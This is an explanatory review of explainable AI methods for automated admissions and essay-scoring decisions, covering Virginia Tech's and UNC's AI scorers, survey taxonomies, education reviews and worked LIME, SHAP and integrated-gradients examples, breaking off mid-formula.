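# Explainable AI for decisions about students and applicants: what the methods offer and what the evidence shows

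## What does it mean to explain an automated decision about a student or applicant?

Explainable artificial intelligence is a set of methods for showing why a computer model produced a particular output. In education, these outputs are mostly scores and predictions, such as a mark on an essay, an estimate of whether a student will fail a course, or a rating of one part of a college application. People who receive these outputs or have to defend them often ask for an explanation, but "explanation" can mean several things that are easy to confuse. A system that Virginia Tech introduced in 2025 illustrates most of them.

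### An essay reader at Virginia Tech

Applicants to Virginia Tech, a public university, write four short essays. Until 2025 two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third person read it if their scores were more than four points apart. For the 2025–26 admissions cycle the university replaced one of the two people with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs*, one person and the model now score each essay, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points. Admissions staff make the final decisions, and the university describes the model's task as confirming the human score.

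Virginia Tech turned to the model because of the volume of applications. It received 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025, then a record, and had about 200 people reading essays. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, reported an estimate by Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrollment management, that the model would save at least 8,000 hours. That is about right, since each applicant writes four essays and a human reader takes an average of two minutes per essay, which comes to roughly 7,700 hours for one reader per essay. Virginia Tech reported 58,052 applications for the following year's class.

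The university is fairly open about procedure. It gives the old and new thresholds, says who decides, and names Louis Hickman, the psychologist who leads the research team. It tells applicants less about the model, saying only that university researchers trained it and tested it for accuracy and fairness, without giving figures. The FAQ doesn't cover individual scores, so an applicant cannot learn from it why an essay might receive a 5, whether she may see the score, or whether she can get feedback or appeal.

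The tighter threshold catches disagreements that the old rule would have let through. But matching scores do not explain why either score was given. A human reader might give an essay an 8 for its candour while the model gives it an 8 for something related to sentence length, and the check would count this as agreement.

### Where else colleges use such models

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) adopted AI scoring before Virginia Tech. It has used a commercial scorer called Project Essay Grade since 2019, according to the university's contract, which The Daily Tar Heel reported on in *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). The scorer rates writing quality from one to four, and admissions readers may override it. Other offices use AI on other parts of the application. Gecker describes a Georgia Tech tool that processes transfer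 students' transcripts, and a California Institute of Technology chatbot that interviews applicants on video about research they have submitted. Faculty then review the interviews. North Carolina State University uses AI to summarise applications and transcripts before a person reads them, while North Carolina Central University told Holman (2025), in *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*, that it uses none.

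Admissions is the best-documented use of AI in 2026. In January, Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reported that admissions departments across the United States were turning to AI to read essays and review transcripts. Arizona State University automates transcript processing, according to The EDU Ledger's *Chatbots, Algorithms and Admissions*. In November, the head of enrollment at Virginia State University credited AI with helping her office process applications faster and identify the students who open its emails, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia State University reports historic fall enrollment* (2026). The evidence on grading coursework and predicting failure is more general. Student Defense's *AI is Rapidly Transforming*, an undated page from an advocacy group, states that schools already use AI to identify students at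 risk of falling behind and increasingly hand grading over to it.

Nobody seems to know how common any of this is. In September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to find out how and how widely colleges use AI in admissions, and how they check that its outputs are accurate and impartial. The committee's letter also mentions reports that some schools use AI, or are considering it, for final admissions decisions. The universities named above do not describe using it that way. For graduate admissions, *The Algorithm at the Gate* (Gooch and Haviland, 2026) found it unclear even what policies institutions have adopted.

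### How a scoring model learns from human scores

A scoring model gives a score to a piece of work, usually text. Its developers start with work that people have already scored. Virginia Tech's researchers used past applicants' essays and the rubric, the written criteria that human readers are meant to follow. UNC used scores from its strongest evaluators.

A program then converts each essay into numbers. In older scorers these are features that an engineer picked, such as average sentence length or the count of spelling errors. In a language model they are long lists of values that the model computes for each word in its context. The model combines the numbers into a predicted score, and a training procedure compares the prediction with the score the human reader gave and adjusts the model's internal weights to shrink the gap. In one common form, if *x*ᵢ stands for essay *i* as numbers,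 *y*ᵢ for its human score and *f*(*x*ᵢ) for the model's prediction, training searches for the weights that make the total squared error as small as possible:

Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))²

Finally, the developers test the model on scored essays they held back, to see whether it has learned a general pattern or just memorised the examples.

Training rewards the model for matching human readers' scores by whatever route works, and the formula includes no separate measure of good writing. If longer essays got higher scores, the model can use length as a shortcut, and if the readers undervalued some group of writers, a model that imitates them well will also score that group too low. The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025) cites Corey Palermo, chief strategy officer of Measurement Incorporated, the company behind Project Essay Grade.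 He says the engine matches characteristics of an essay with the scores that human graders assigned, much as Netflix matches viewing habits with recommendations, and does not read the essay as a person would.

Anyone can see how a model with half a dozen features and a weight for each reaches its score. A large language model can have billions of weights. No single weight corresponds to a line of the rubric, and the effect of any word depends on the words around it, so developers can inspect every weight and still be unable to tell what the model rewards. Explanation can also be harder when an outside company owns the model. UNC, for example, sends essays without identifying information to Measurement Incorporated, which sends back scores.

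More detailed output from a model only partly explains its decision. Chalkbeat's *How researchers see AI helping university admissions officers comb through college essays* (2023) describes a project in which admissions officers rated essays on seven characteristics, and researchers trained a model on those ratings to detect qualities such as teamwork and intrinsic motivation. A "teamwork" label is more informative than a score of 3 out of 4, but it doesn't show what in the essay produced the label.

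### Four things people call an explanation

Suppose a rejected applicant writes to Virginia Tech and asks for an explanation. The university could send back four quite different replies.

It could describe its **process**: who and what scores the essays, in which order, and under which rules. The FAQ already does this. Student Defense (2026) also recommends this kind of disclosure, saying colleges should disclose their use of AI before applicants apply. Anika Singh, a high-school senior newly admitted to UNC, told The Daily Tar Heel that she learned of the essay scorer only after her acceptance and wished the university had been more open about it. But a university can describe its process fully and truthfully even if no one understands the model it uses.

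A second reply would describe the **model's general behaviour**: what it tends to reward over thousands of essays, how closely its scores match those of human readers, and for which students it goes wrong. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared language models with a traditional essay scorer and found that both departed from human scores for English language learners. The traditional scorer had larger overall gaps, while the language models had subtler disparities. This finding would be useful to a university choosing between scorers, but an English learner who received a 5 could not tell from it whether her score was too low.

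The applicant probably wants the **reason for her score**, meaning what in her essay led the model to give it a 5 when another essay got an 8. Most explainable AI methods are meant to give this reason, whether they highlight words in the essay or have a language model write out its reasons. Human readers sometimes record their reasons too. Shivan Shah, a UNC graduate who looked at his admissions file in 2020, found that his reader had written specific comments mentioning his essay. But a reader's comments may not capture what influenced the decision either, so human readers do not automatically give better explanations.

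The last possible reply is a **justification**, an argument that the decision was right. To make that argument, the university needs standards from outside the model, such as its rubric, its educational aims and a view of fairness. An accurate reason for a score can count heavily against the decision, for instance if the model penalised an unusual but correct turn of phrase. The decision also rests on much more than the essays, so even a flawless account of one essay score might not explain the rejection. Virginia Tech's profile on Common App, the shared application platform, lists course rigor, grades, intended major and personal qualities among the factors its staff review.

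Much of the public discussion switches between these without distinguishing them. In Virginia Tech's announcement, Espinoza said the university was committed to using its new tools "thoughtfully and transparently", but the transparency it offered was about the process. Virginia Tech and UNC both say that people make the final decisions, which also describes the process. It is useful for applicants to know who is answerable for the outcome, but that person may still have no idea why the model gave an essay a 5.

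### Faithful, plausible, actionable

An explanation can address the right question and still be faithful but not plausible, or the reverse. It is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what drove the model's output, and *plausible* to the degree that it seems reasonable to people.

A simple hypothetical essay scorer illustrates the difference. It starts every essay at 2 points, adds a point for every 40 words and another for every semicolon, and ignores everything else. A 200-word essay about an applicant's work at a food bank, with two semicolons, gets 2 + 5 + 2 = 9 points.

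One explanation of the 9 is that two of the points came from semicolons. This is faithful, because replacing the semicolons with full stops lowers the score to 7. It is also implausible, because no admissions reader would accept semicolons as a reason to admit anyone. Another explanation is that the essay scored well because the writer describes the food bank in concrete detail and reflects on what the work taught her. Most readers would find that convincing, but it is false of this scorer, which would have given a 9 to any 200 words with two semicolons, on any subject.

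A university should prefer the semicolon explanation, even though it looks odd, because it exposes a defect in the scorer that the food-bank explanation would have hidden. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but to check whether it is faithful they have to go back to the model, for example by changing the essay and scoring it again. That takes a minute with a three-term formula. With a large language model, nobody has a formula simple enough to check against, and such models are good at producing fluent, sensible-sounding reasons. This doesn't mean that plausible explanations are usually false, only that sounding reasonable is weak evidence of how the score came about.

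Another property is *actionability*, which is whether the person who receives an explanation can do something useful with it. This depends largely on who that person is and when the explanation arrives. Virginia Tech expected to send its first decisions under the new system in late January, and an applicant who learned then why an essay scored 5 could not have revised it for that cycle. A student who gets the same comment on a draft a week before the deadline can still revise it. The action also has to be useful. An applicant who knew about the semicolons could raise her score next time by adding more of them, but this would not improve her essay. A reader at an office like UNC's, where staff may override the scorer, could use the same information to correct the score.

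Three groups have a stake in these explanations. Applicants, and students whose work a model has scored, want to know whether the model treated them fairly and what they could change, regardless of what the law entitles them to. Instructors must decide whether to accept a score before it becomes a grade or feedback under their own name. Administrators, including admissions staff, are responsible for thousands of scores and need to find out where the model goes wrong before applicants or the press do.

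## What kinds of explanation do the surveys describe, and what do they leave out?

Computer scientists have published many surveys of explainable AI, and most of them sort the methods in much the same way. The categories help a reader find out what methods exist, but they are less useful for choosing what to send a rejected applicant, because most of them describe how a method works rather than who can use the result. A related problem with reviews of explainable AI in education is that they cover many studies that produced explanations but few that checked them.

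### The scheme the surveys share

*Model Interpretability in the Educational Data Mining Context* (Carvalho, Mattos and Aguiar, 2026) sets out three distinctions that recur across the field. The first is between models kept simple enough to follow, such as a short decision tree, and post-hoc explanations, which come from running a separate procedure on a finished model. The second is between local explanations, which cover one prediction, and global explanations, which cover the model as a whole. The third is between model-specific methods, which read a model's internal structure and so work only on that type of model, and model-agnostic methods, which need only the inputs and outputs.

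*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing tissue images, treats these distinctions as independent, so a method's category on one does not determine its category on the others. In practice, some combinations are more common than others. Most methods in pathology are post-hoc, model-specific and local, whereas researchers who predict student performance mostly use model-agnostic ones.

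A university admissions office that buys its scores from an outside company, as UNC's does, cannot look inside the model. It could still use a model-agnostic method if the company let it submit many altered copies of the same essay. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), methods tied to a model type are generally more precise, so the office would have to use the less precise tools.

An applicant would care little about any of this. What she would notice is the form of the explanation.

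### What a rejected applicant would be shown

The hypothetical scorer described earlier counts only words and semicolons. A rejected applicant who wrote 120 words without a semicolon would get 2 starting points, 3 for length and none for semicolons, for a total of 5.

This scorer is an interpretable model, so the university could send her the calculation. She would see every factor that counted toward her score and could check the arithmetic herself.

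With a more complex model, the university might send her a feature attribution, which gives each feature, word or sentence a share of the model's output. If the average essay has 160 words and two semicolons and scores 8, the attribution would show that she lost one point for length and two for semicolons. A language model works on the text itself, so she would more likely see her essay with some words shaded for raising the score and others for lowering it.

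A student might be given the rule "Any essay of 120 to 159 words with no semicolons scores 5." Under this rule, her essay's length and lack of semicolons were enough to determine her score, so nothing else she wrote made a difference. Researchers can also train a short decision tree, called a surrogate, to imitate a complex model over thousands of essays. The student would then get the branch that her essay falls into, but that branch could misdescribe the model.

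An explanation by example would show her other essays, perhaps the one the model treats as most like hers and one that scored 8. She would have to work out what the similar essays have in common, and she would probably look at their subject matter and miss the punctuation. The university would also need permission to show her other applicants' essays.

One counterfactual explanation for her score is that the same essay would have scored 8 with three semicolons. Another is that it would have scored 8 at 240 words with no semicolons. Both are true, and someone has to decide which to send her.

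Concept-based explanations describe the model's behaviour in terms of qualities that people recognise. A student or applicant might see a high value for "concrete detail" and a low one for "reflection", with the weight of each in the score. One design, the concept-bottleneck model, estimates these qualities first and then computes the score from them. Labels like these are easy to grasp but can be hard to act on. Gunasekara and Saarela's review of earlier reviews, *Explainability in Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics*, contrasts "actively reading", which is easy to explain to a teacher, with "uses annotations", a plain record from which a student can see what to do.

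Lastly, a language model could write her a paragraph of reasons in the style of a human reader's comment. She might find this the most satisfying reply, but any reason other than length and semicolons would be false for this scorer.

Several of these forms of explanation can also describe the model as a whole. For example, an administrator could average the attributions over all essays and learn, before the next cycle, that the scorer rewards semicolons.

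### From 2020 to the surveys of language models

Surveys of explainable AI settled early on a common way to classify explanations. A widely cited 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues separated models that are transparent in themselves from post-hoc techniques, and defined explainability relative to an audience. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ali et al., 2023) examined 410 articles published between January 2016 and October 2022 and organised the subject along four axes. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) lists these axes as the data, the model, post-hoc explanation and the evaluation of explanations.

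Two of the four, explaining the data and evaluating explanations, go beyond the older division. For an essay scorer, explaining the data would mean describing the past essays and human scores from which the model learned. Evaluation means asking whether an explanation is good, which a list of techniques cannot settle. Few surveys followed Ali et al. in covering data. Paterakis and colleagues found that most earlier surveys concentrate on model predictions, and that even fewer cover the model's robustness or fairness than cover data. They propose explaining every stage of the work, from the data and the set-up of the analysis to how the results reach the user.

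The basic ways surveys classify explanation methods had changed little by 2026. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) covers more than 300 publications and sorts methods by scope, model dependence, type of explanation and timing.

Surveys of language models have changed the scheme more. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that techniques developed for simpler models often transfer badly to language models, and it sorts methods first by the model's architecture. An encoder-only model such as BERT reads a whole text and turns it into numbers. A decoder-only model such as GPT-4 writes text one piece at a time, and an encoder-decoder model combines the two. A scorer built on BERT returns a score but cannot write a reason for it, while one built on GPT-4 can easily do both, so the kind of explanation an applicant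 could get may depend on which product the university bought.

Palikhe and colleagues tabulate 24 methods. Twenty are post-hoc, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that most techniques for these models are post-hoc. The other four work at what Palikhe and colleagues call prompt time, when the model writes out its reasoning or a justification along with its answer. These four don't fit neatly into the older scheme, because the model is no more interpretable than before, yet no separate procedure has produced the explanation.

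Their table also includes families of methods that the general surveys barely cover. One is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal values to find out what information they hold. Probing might show that a scoring model's internal values encode sentence structure, but not whether sentence structure affected anyone's score, so it is a tool for developers. Because the models in the table date from 2023 or earlier, the table is a better guide to the kinds of method available than to how well they work on the models a university would use in 2026.

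### Where the surveys classify differently

The most consequential disagreement is over whether attention weights count as intrinsic or post-hoc explanations. In a language model, these weights govern how much each word's representation draws on the surrounding words, and software can display them as a heat map over an essay. The pathology survey counts them as intrinsic because they are part of the model's computation. *T-MoXAI* (2026), which presents an explanation framework for data that change over time, does the same, but adds that recent research has questioned whether the weights faithfully represent the model's reasoning. Palikhe and colleagues list attention-based tools as post-hoc, presumably because somebody has to extract and display the weights afterwards.

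The label matters because an admissions officer who hears that a heat map is "intrinsic" may trust it as she would trust the sum 2 + 3 + 0. That sum is the whole calculation, while the weights in the heat map are only one of many parts of the calculation behind the score. She can learn from the label where the weights came from, but not whether they account for the score.

Other differences do less harm. Anchors are a method for finding conditions that are enough to keep one prediction the same, much like the rule about 120 to 159 words. Popoola and Sheppard classify them as rules, while Paterakis and colleagues group them with example-based explanations. *GFGE* (2026) points out that hybrid methods, such as counterfactuals that use attributions to decide what to change, can fit several categories at once. The basic vocabulary also varies. Paterakis and colleagues link interpretability to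 *how* a model reached its decision and explainability to *why*, whereas Carvalho and colleagues use the two words interchangeably.

### What the reviews of education count

Reviews of explainable AI in education are mostly recent and differ in scope. Carvalho and colleagues searched five databases for work in educational data mining, the statistical study of data about students. Altukhi and Pradhan gathered definitions and reported difficulties in *Systematic Literature Review* (2025), then returned to the difficulties in a larger review, *Integrating Explainable AI in Education* (2026). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches in Primary Education* (Prentzas and Binopoulou, 2025) covers younger children. *Explainability in Predictive Learning Dashboards*, a conference poster, covers displays that show teachers predictions about their students. *The Review of Studies on Explainable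 Artificial Intelligence in Educational Research* covers educational research generally.

| Review | Subject and period | Works kept | Some of its results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho and colleagues | Educational data mining, 2017–2024 | 65 studies | SHAP in 22, LIME in 16; 11 tried to measure interpretability |
| Altukhi and Pradhan (2025) | Education, 2020 to August 2023 | 19 studies | 15 definitions, 62 challenges |
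| Altukhi and Pradhan (2026) | Education | 35 articles | 95 challenges, five advancements |
| Gunasekara and Saarela | Reviews of student-data models, 2000 to January 2024 | 10 reviews | None discussed how to measure an explanation's quality |
| Prentzas and Binopoulou | Primary education, 2019–2025 | 23 papers | SHAP the most used method |
| *Explainability in Predictive Learning Dashboards* | Teacher dashboards, 2015–2025 | 22 studies | Gap between technical explanation and classroom use |
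| *The Review of Studies on Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Educational Research* | Educational research, 2019–2024 | 35 studies | Names SHAP and LIME among the methods |

Adding the totals together would count some studies more than once. Papers by Chou (2021) and by Jang and colleagues (2022), for example, are in both the set of 65 and the set of 19.

Altukhi and Pradhan list fifteen definitions of explainable AI from 19 studies and conclude that the lack of a standard definition causes confusion. The list is less varied than its length suggests, because three of the definitions are nearly the same sentence, describing explainable AI as methods that let human experts understand the results. Among the others, one describes an ability of machines, another "a movement", and a third a technique for analysing how an individual student learns. The three similar definitions perhaps matter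 most to an applicant, because by their wording an explanation succeeds once an expert understands it, even if the person who received the score does not.

The dominant methods are SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features by a rule from game theory, and LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around one input. Both produce attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They work on any model, so a researcher can add them at the end of a project without changing anything else. Of the 65 studies that Carvalho and colleagues mapped, 12 relied on inherently interpretable models and only five used counterfactual explanations.

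A paper can report using SHAP or a similar method and still explain little. Carvalho and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a paper concentrates on predictive accuracy and ends with a section showing that interpretation is possible. One study in their sample, by Kumar and Sharma, applied LIME to two students, one with satisfactory results and one without. Choi, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, found that researchers who predict performance in computer science and related subjects mostly use SHAP to explain the whole model and seldom to explain predictions for individual students. This gives a department a ranking of what predicts failure, which may well be useful, but it gives a student little information about her own prediction.

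### How many studies checked the explanations?

Carvalho and colleagues found that only 11 of the 65 studies (17 per cent) tried to measure interpretability, and their measures had little in common. Several studies counted or inspected rules, on the reasonable assumption that people follow a short list more easily than a long one. One limited the number of rules per class, citing the finding that people can hold about seven items in mind. An explanation can score well on such measures because it is simple and still describe the model incorrectly.

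None of the 11 is described as a test of faithfulness, though two seem close. In a 2023 study, Carvalho, Mattos and Aguiar grouped many LIME explanations into a few core ones and measured how often predictions based on the core explanations agreed with the model's own, which is close to a measure of fidelity. Cavus and Kuzilek assessed counterfactual explanations for several properties, including validity, which usually means that the proposed change alters the model's output. If both count, about 3 per cent of the studies checked an explanation against the model it was supposed to explain.

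Studies that involve students or teachers are about as rare. One of the 11, by Lallé and colleagues, interviewed experienced instructors about the rules a system had produced. None of the 11 measured interpretability by asking students. Gunasekara and Saarela cite an estimate by Nauta and colleagues that one in five studies of explainable AI, across all fields, evaluates explanations with users. The comparison is rough, because the 11 studies set out to measure interpretability, and some of the other 54 may have consulted teachers for other reasons. Even so, education does not seem to be ahead of other fields in involving users, although its researchers have teachers and students close at hand.

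Older reviews found even less. According to Carvalho and colleagues, Alamri and Alharbi reviewed explainable predictions of student performance from 2015 to 2020 and found no study with any metric for explainability. Gunasekara and Saarela found no discussion of such metrics in any of their ten reviews, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Only four of the ten came from their database search. They found the other six by following references, and some of those cover student prediction in general, where there was no particular reason to discuss the quality of explanations.

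*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a doctoral thesis, notes that recent work on models for education that are interpretable from the start has also not assessed whether people understand the models or can act on what they learn from them.

### Where are admissions and essays?

These reviews hardly cover admissions or essay scoring. Carvalho and colleagues sort their 65 studies into 12 contexts. Forty-seven studies predict performance, and seven trace what a student knows from one exercise to the next. Others cover career counselling, the choice of academic pathway and the risk of defaulting on a student loan, but none of the contexts is admissions or essay scoring. Only one study in the sample used a large language model, to work out which concepts a student should learn before others. Gunasekara and Saarela mention admissions only in passing,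 as a task that a certain type of classifier can help with.

Part of this gap comes from how the reviewers searched. Carvalho and colleagues required the phrase "educational data mining" and acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work outside that field. Altukhi and Pradhan used a script to discard articles whose titles lacked terms such as "XAI" or "explainable". A paper that thoroughly tests explanations of automated essay scores but calls them feedback could have failed both filters. The reviews therefore show that the best-known counts describe something other than explanations of essay scores, but they cannot show that nobody has studied such explanations.

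Reviews of algorithms in education also identify limited explainability as a problem, but do not solve it. *A Systematic Review of Pretrained Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) lists explainability among the limitations of current scorers. McConvey, Guha and colleagues (2023) reviewed algorithms in higher education and found a trend towards deep learning and automated decisions, with less interpretability. They also found that most of the work did not use methods that start from the people affected.

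The difference in subject is important because a dropout predictor is much easier to explain than an essay scorer. The model in Jang and colleagues' study used 13 features of students' work on an online platform, 12 about online behaviour and one about assessment. A bar chart of 13 features fits on a page, and a teacher knows what each of them means. An essay has hundreds of words whose effects depend on one another, so a bar for the word "however" means very little alone. Success in explaining dropout predictors with SHAP is weak evidence that SHAP would serve applicants well when a model scores their essays.

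### Which method for whom?

One could object that this literature sorts methods by technique and gives little guidance on which to use for whom. The axes the surveys share (timing, scope and access) all describe the method. *GFGE* similarly objects that the usual reasons for wanting explanations do not specify how to structure them or how to reconcile different people's needs. In education, Carvalho and colleagues found that researchers who trace students' knowledge tend to use explanations specific to their models, while those who predict performance use model-agnostic ones. The choice seems to depend more on the model's architecture than on anyone's needs.

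The objection is unfair to some of the surveys, however. Ali et al. argue for tailoring explanations to types of user, and supply questions to ask under each of their four axes. Paterakis and colleagues go much further, with a bank of 112 questions arranged by whether the user is a data scientist, a data analyst or a domain expert. An admissions reader would count as a domain expert, but the bank has no questions for applicants, who are not users in this sense. A university would learn a lot from the survey about what its staff might ask, but almost nothing about which method would answer their questions, because the survey's table of methods marks every family of post-hoc explanation as suitable for all users.

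Other work does mention the people being judged. Langer and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Carvalho and colleagues, distinguish five classes of stakeholder, including "affected parties". *A Systematic Literature Review of the Latest Advancements in XAI* (Altukhi, Pradhan and Aljohani, 2025) found that 12 of 30 recent papers dealt with users and system design. It also lists people affected by AI decisions as stakeholders, but describes only end-users and developers in any detail. Altukhi and colleagues had meant to concentrate on education, but widened the review because they found too few studies in that field.

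The 2025 European report *Explainable AI in education* has a chapter on the perspectives of different stakeholders. Bortolaso (2025) summarises its recommendations that the public be trained to interpret explanations and ask relevant questions, and that explanations for students support planning and reflection. These aims are sensible, but they concern what people should be able to do with an explanation, and an office would still have to choose an explanation method.

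Popoola and Sheppard come closest to giving practical instructions. They provide a decision guide for choosing methods, a list of ways explanations fail, and a six-step audit that runs from automated measurements to checks with people. Their four areas of application are credit, criminal justice, healthcare and employment. Hiring is similar enough to admissions that a university could use much of the procedure, though it would have to adapt the steps to essays.

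They also raise a question that the sorting of techniques passes over, which is whether explanations treat groups of people alike. Their condition is that two people who match on everything relevant to the decision should have the same chance of receiving any given explanation, whatever group they belong to. If *E* is the explanation, *x* the relevant facts and *A* the group, then for any two groups *a* and *b*:

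P(*E* | *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*E* | *x*, *A* = *b*)

If two applicants with equally good essays both receive a 5, but the model marks one down for vocabulary and the other for structure only because they belong to different groups, the condition fails. Popoola and Sheppard argue that meeting the condition would still not be enough, because the same explanation can be clear to one group and unclear to another. An applicant whose school has a college counsellor may know how to act on "limited reflection", for example, while one who is the first in her family to apply may not. Popoola and Sheppard use the term "epistemic fairness" for an equal ability to understand and act on an explanation, which no existing metric measures.

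## How do feature attributions and counterfactual explanations work?

Feature attributions divide a score among the features of the input, and counterfactual explanations state a change that would have altered the outcome. Both methods work by running a model on altered inputs. Whoever uses them must first make choices that can change what an applicant is told about the same score.

In a small invented example, a model scores applicants on two yes/no features, high grades and a strong essay, and the university admits anyone who scores at least 9.

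| | Weak essay | Strong essay |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower grades** | 4 | 5 |
| **High grades** | 7 | 10 |

The two features interact. A strong essay adds one point for an applicant with lower grades and three points for an applicant with high grades. The essay's value therefore depends on the applicant's grades, but an attribution method still has to assign the essay a single value.

### LIME: a simple formula fitted around one input

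*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) sets out how LIME fits a simple model, which is usually a weighted sum.

1. Describe the applicant as a list of features that are present or absent. She has both, so her list is (1, 1).
2. Make altered copies of her by switching features off at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
4. Give each copy a weight, so that copies more like the original count for more.
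5. Fit a linear formula to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The formula here is *g*(*z*) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + φ₂*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are 1 or 0 for grades and essay. LIME picks the coefficients that make the weighted squared error as small as possible:

Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

In this sum, *f* is the model and π(*z*) is the weight of copy *z*. With only two features there are four possible copies, so LIME can use them all. If all four have equal weight, grades get 4 points and the essay gets 2. If each missing feature halves a copy's weight, grades get 4.33 and the essay gets 2.33. We can't tell from the model which weighting is right. Ribeiro and colleagues use a weight that falls exponentially with distance, at a rate the user sets.

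With the halved weights, the fitted formula gives this applicant 9.78, while the model gives her 10. Some error is unavoidable because a plain sum cannot reproduce the interaction between grades and essay. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a linear explanation may not be faithful where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest showing the user how well the formula fits.

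Most inputs have far more than two features, so LIME can try only a sample of the possible copies. A second run draws a different sample and may return different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, they divide its score among the features. The method adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the score, and averages those changes over every possible order.

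An applicant with neither feature scores 4, and an applicant with both scores 10. If grades come first, they raise the score by 3, to 7, and the essay then adds another 3. If the essay comes first, it adds 1, and grades then add 5. Averaging the two orders gives grades (3 + 5)/2 = 4 points and the essay (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which together account for the whole 6-point gap.

The general formula for feature *i*, when there are *n* features in a set *N*, is

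φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. For grades there are two such groups, the empty group and the essay alone. Each has a weight of one half, so the formula gives ½(7 − 4) + ½(10 − 5) = 4.

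Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on these values. They proved that, among explanations that take the form of a sum, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- The shares add up to the model's actual output.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets nothing.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall.

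LIME with its usual weights can break the first condition, and the 9.78 is an example. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP. It forces the formula to match the model exactly when all features are present and when none are. In the example, the formula must then equal 10 with all features and 4 with none, and the best fit gives attributions of 4 and 2.

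The proof takes *v*(*S*) as given, but most models cannot score an input with missing features, so somebody has to decide what to substitute for them. The proof therefore does not show that SHAP finds the one correct explanation.

### One score, several explanations

So far, an absent feature has counted as a "no", so the baseline, or point of comparison, has been an applicant with neither feature. One applicant had high grades and a weak essay. She scored 7, and the university rejected her.

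Compared with an applicant who has neither strong grades nor a strong essay, her grades add 3 points and her essay adds 0, because both applicants have weak essays. Compared with an applicant who has both, her grades add 0 and her essay subtracts 3. An analyst could also compare her with the average of a pool in which all four combinations of strong or weak grades and essays are equally common, which is closer to how people often use SHAP.

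| Baseline | Baseline score | Grades | Essay | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 4 | +3 | 0 | 7 |
| Both features | 10 | 0 | −3 | 7 |
| Average of the pool | 6.5 | +1.75 | −1.25 | 7 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The first row explains why she got 7 rather than 4, and the second why she got 7 rather than 10. If the university sent her only the first row, she would read that her essay made no difference, even though a stronger essay would have got her in.

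The university therefore has to state its baseline and defend it. For a rejected applicant, a comparison with an admitted applicant is easier to defend, because she is asking why she fell short of admission. The pool average is more useful to an administrator who wants to know how the model treats the applicant relative to everyone else.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions should change with the baseline, since changing the baseline changes the question being answered. They consider this a failure only when researchers omit the baseline or present their result as the only possible one. Their ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions includes the baseline. That is reasonable advice for researchers, but an applicant would need the baseline described in plain words, such as "compared with an applicant who had high grades and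 a strong essay".

Choices like these are one reason methods disagree about the same model. Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting the Explainers*, trained a separate model for each of nine university courses to predict which students would pass, using 110 features of their online activity. LIME and SHAP did not agree on the important features for any of the nine. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods may have been measuring different things, so the disagreement doesn't show that any one of them made a mistake. But a department that runs only SHAP could get a different list of warning signs from one that runs only LIME.

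### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes when one input moves slightly. It fails as a measure of that input's importance where the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the curve 1 − e^(−5*x*), which climbs from 0 to about 0.993 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. At *x* = 1 its slope is only about 0.034, so the gradient makes *x* look nearly irrelevant.

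Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get round this by adding up gradients along the whole straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the input *x*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

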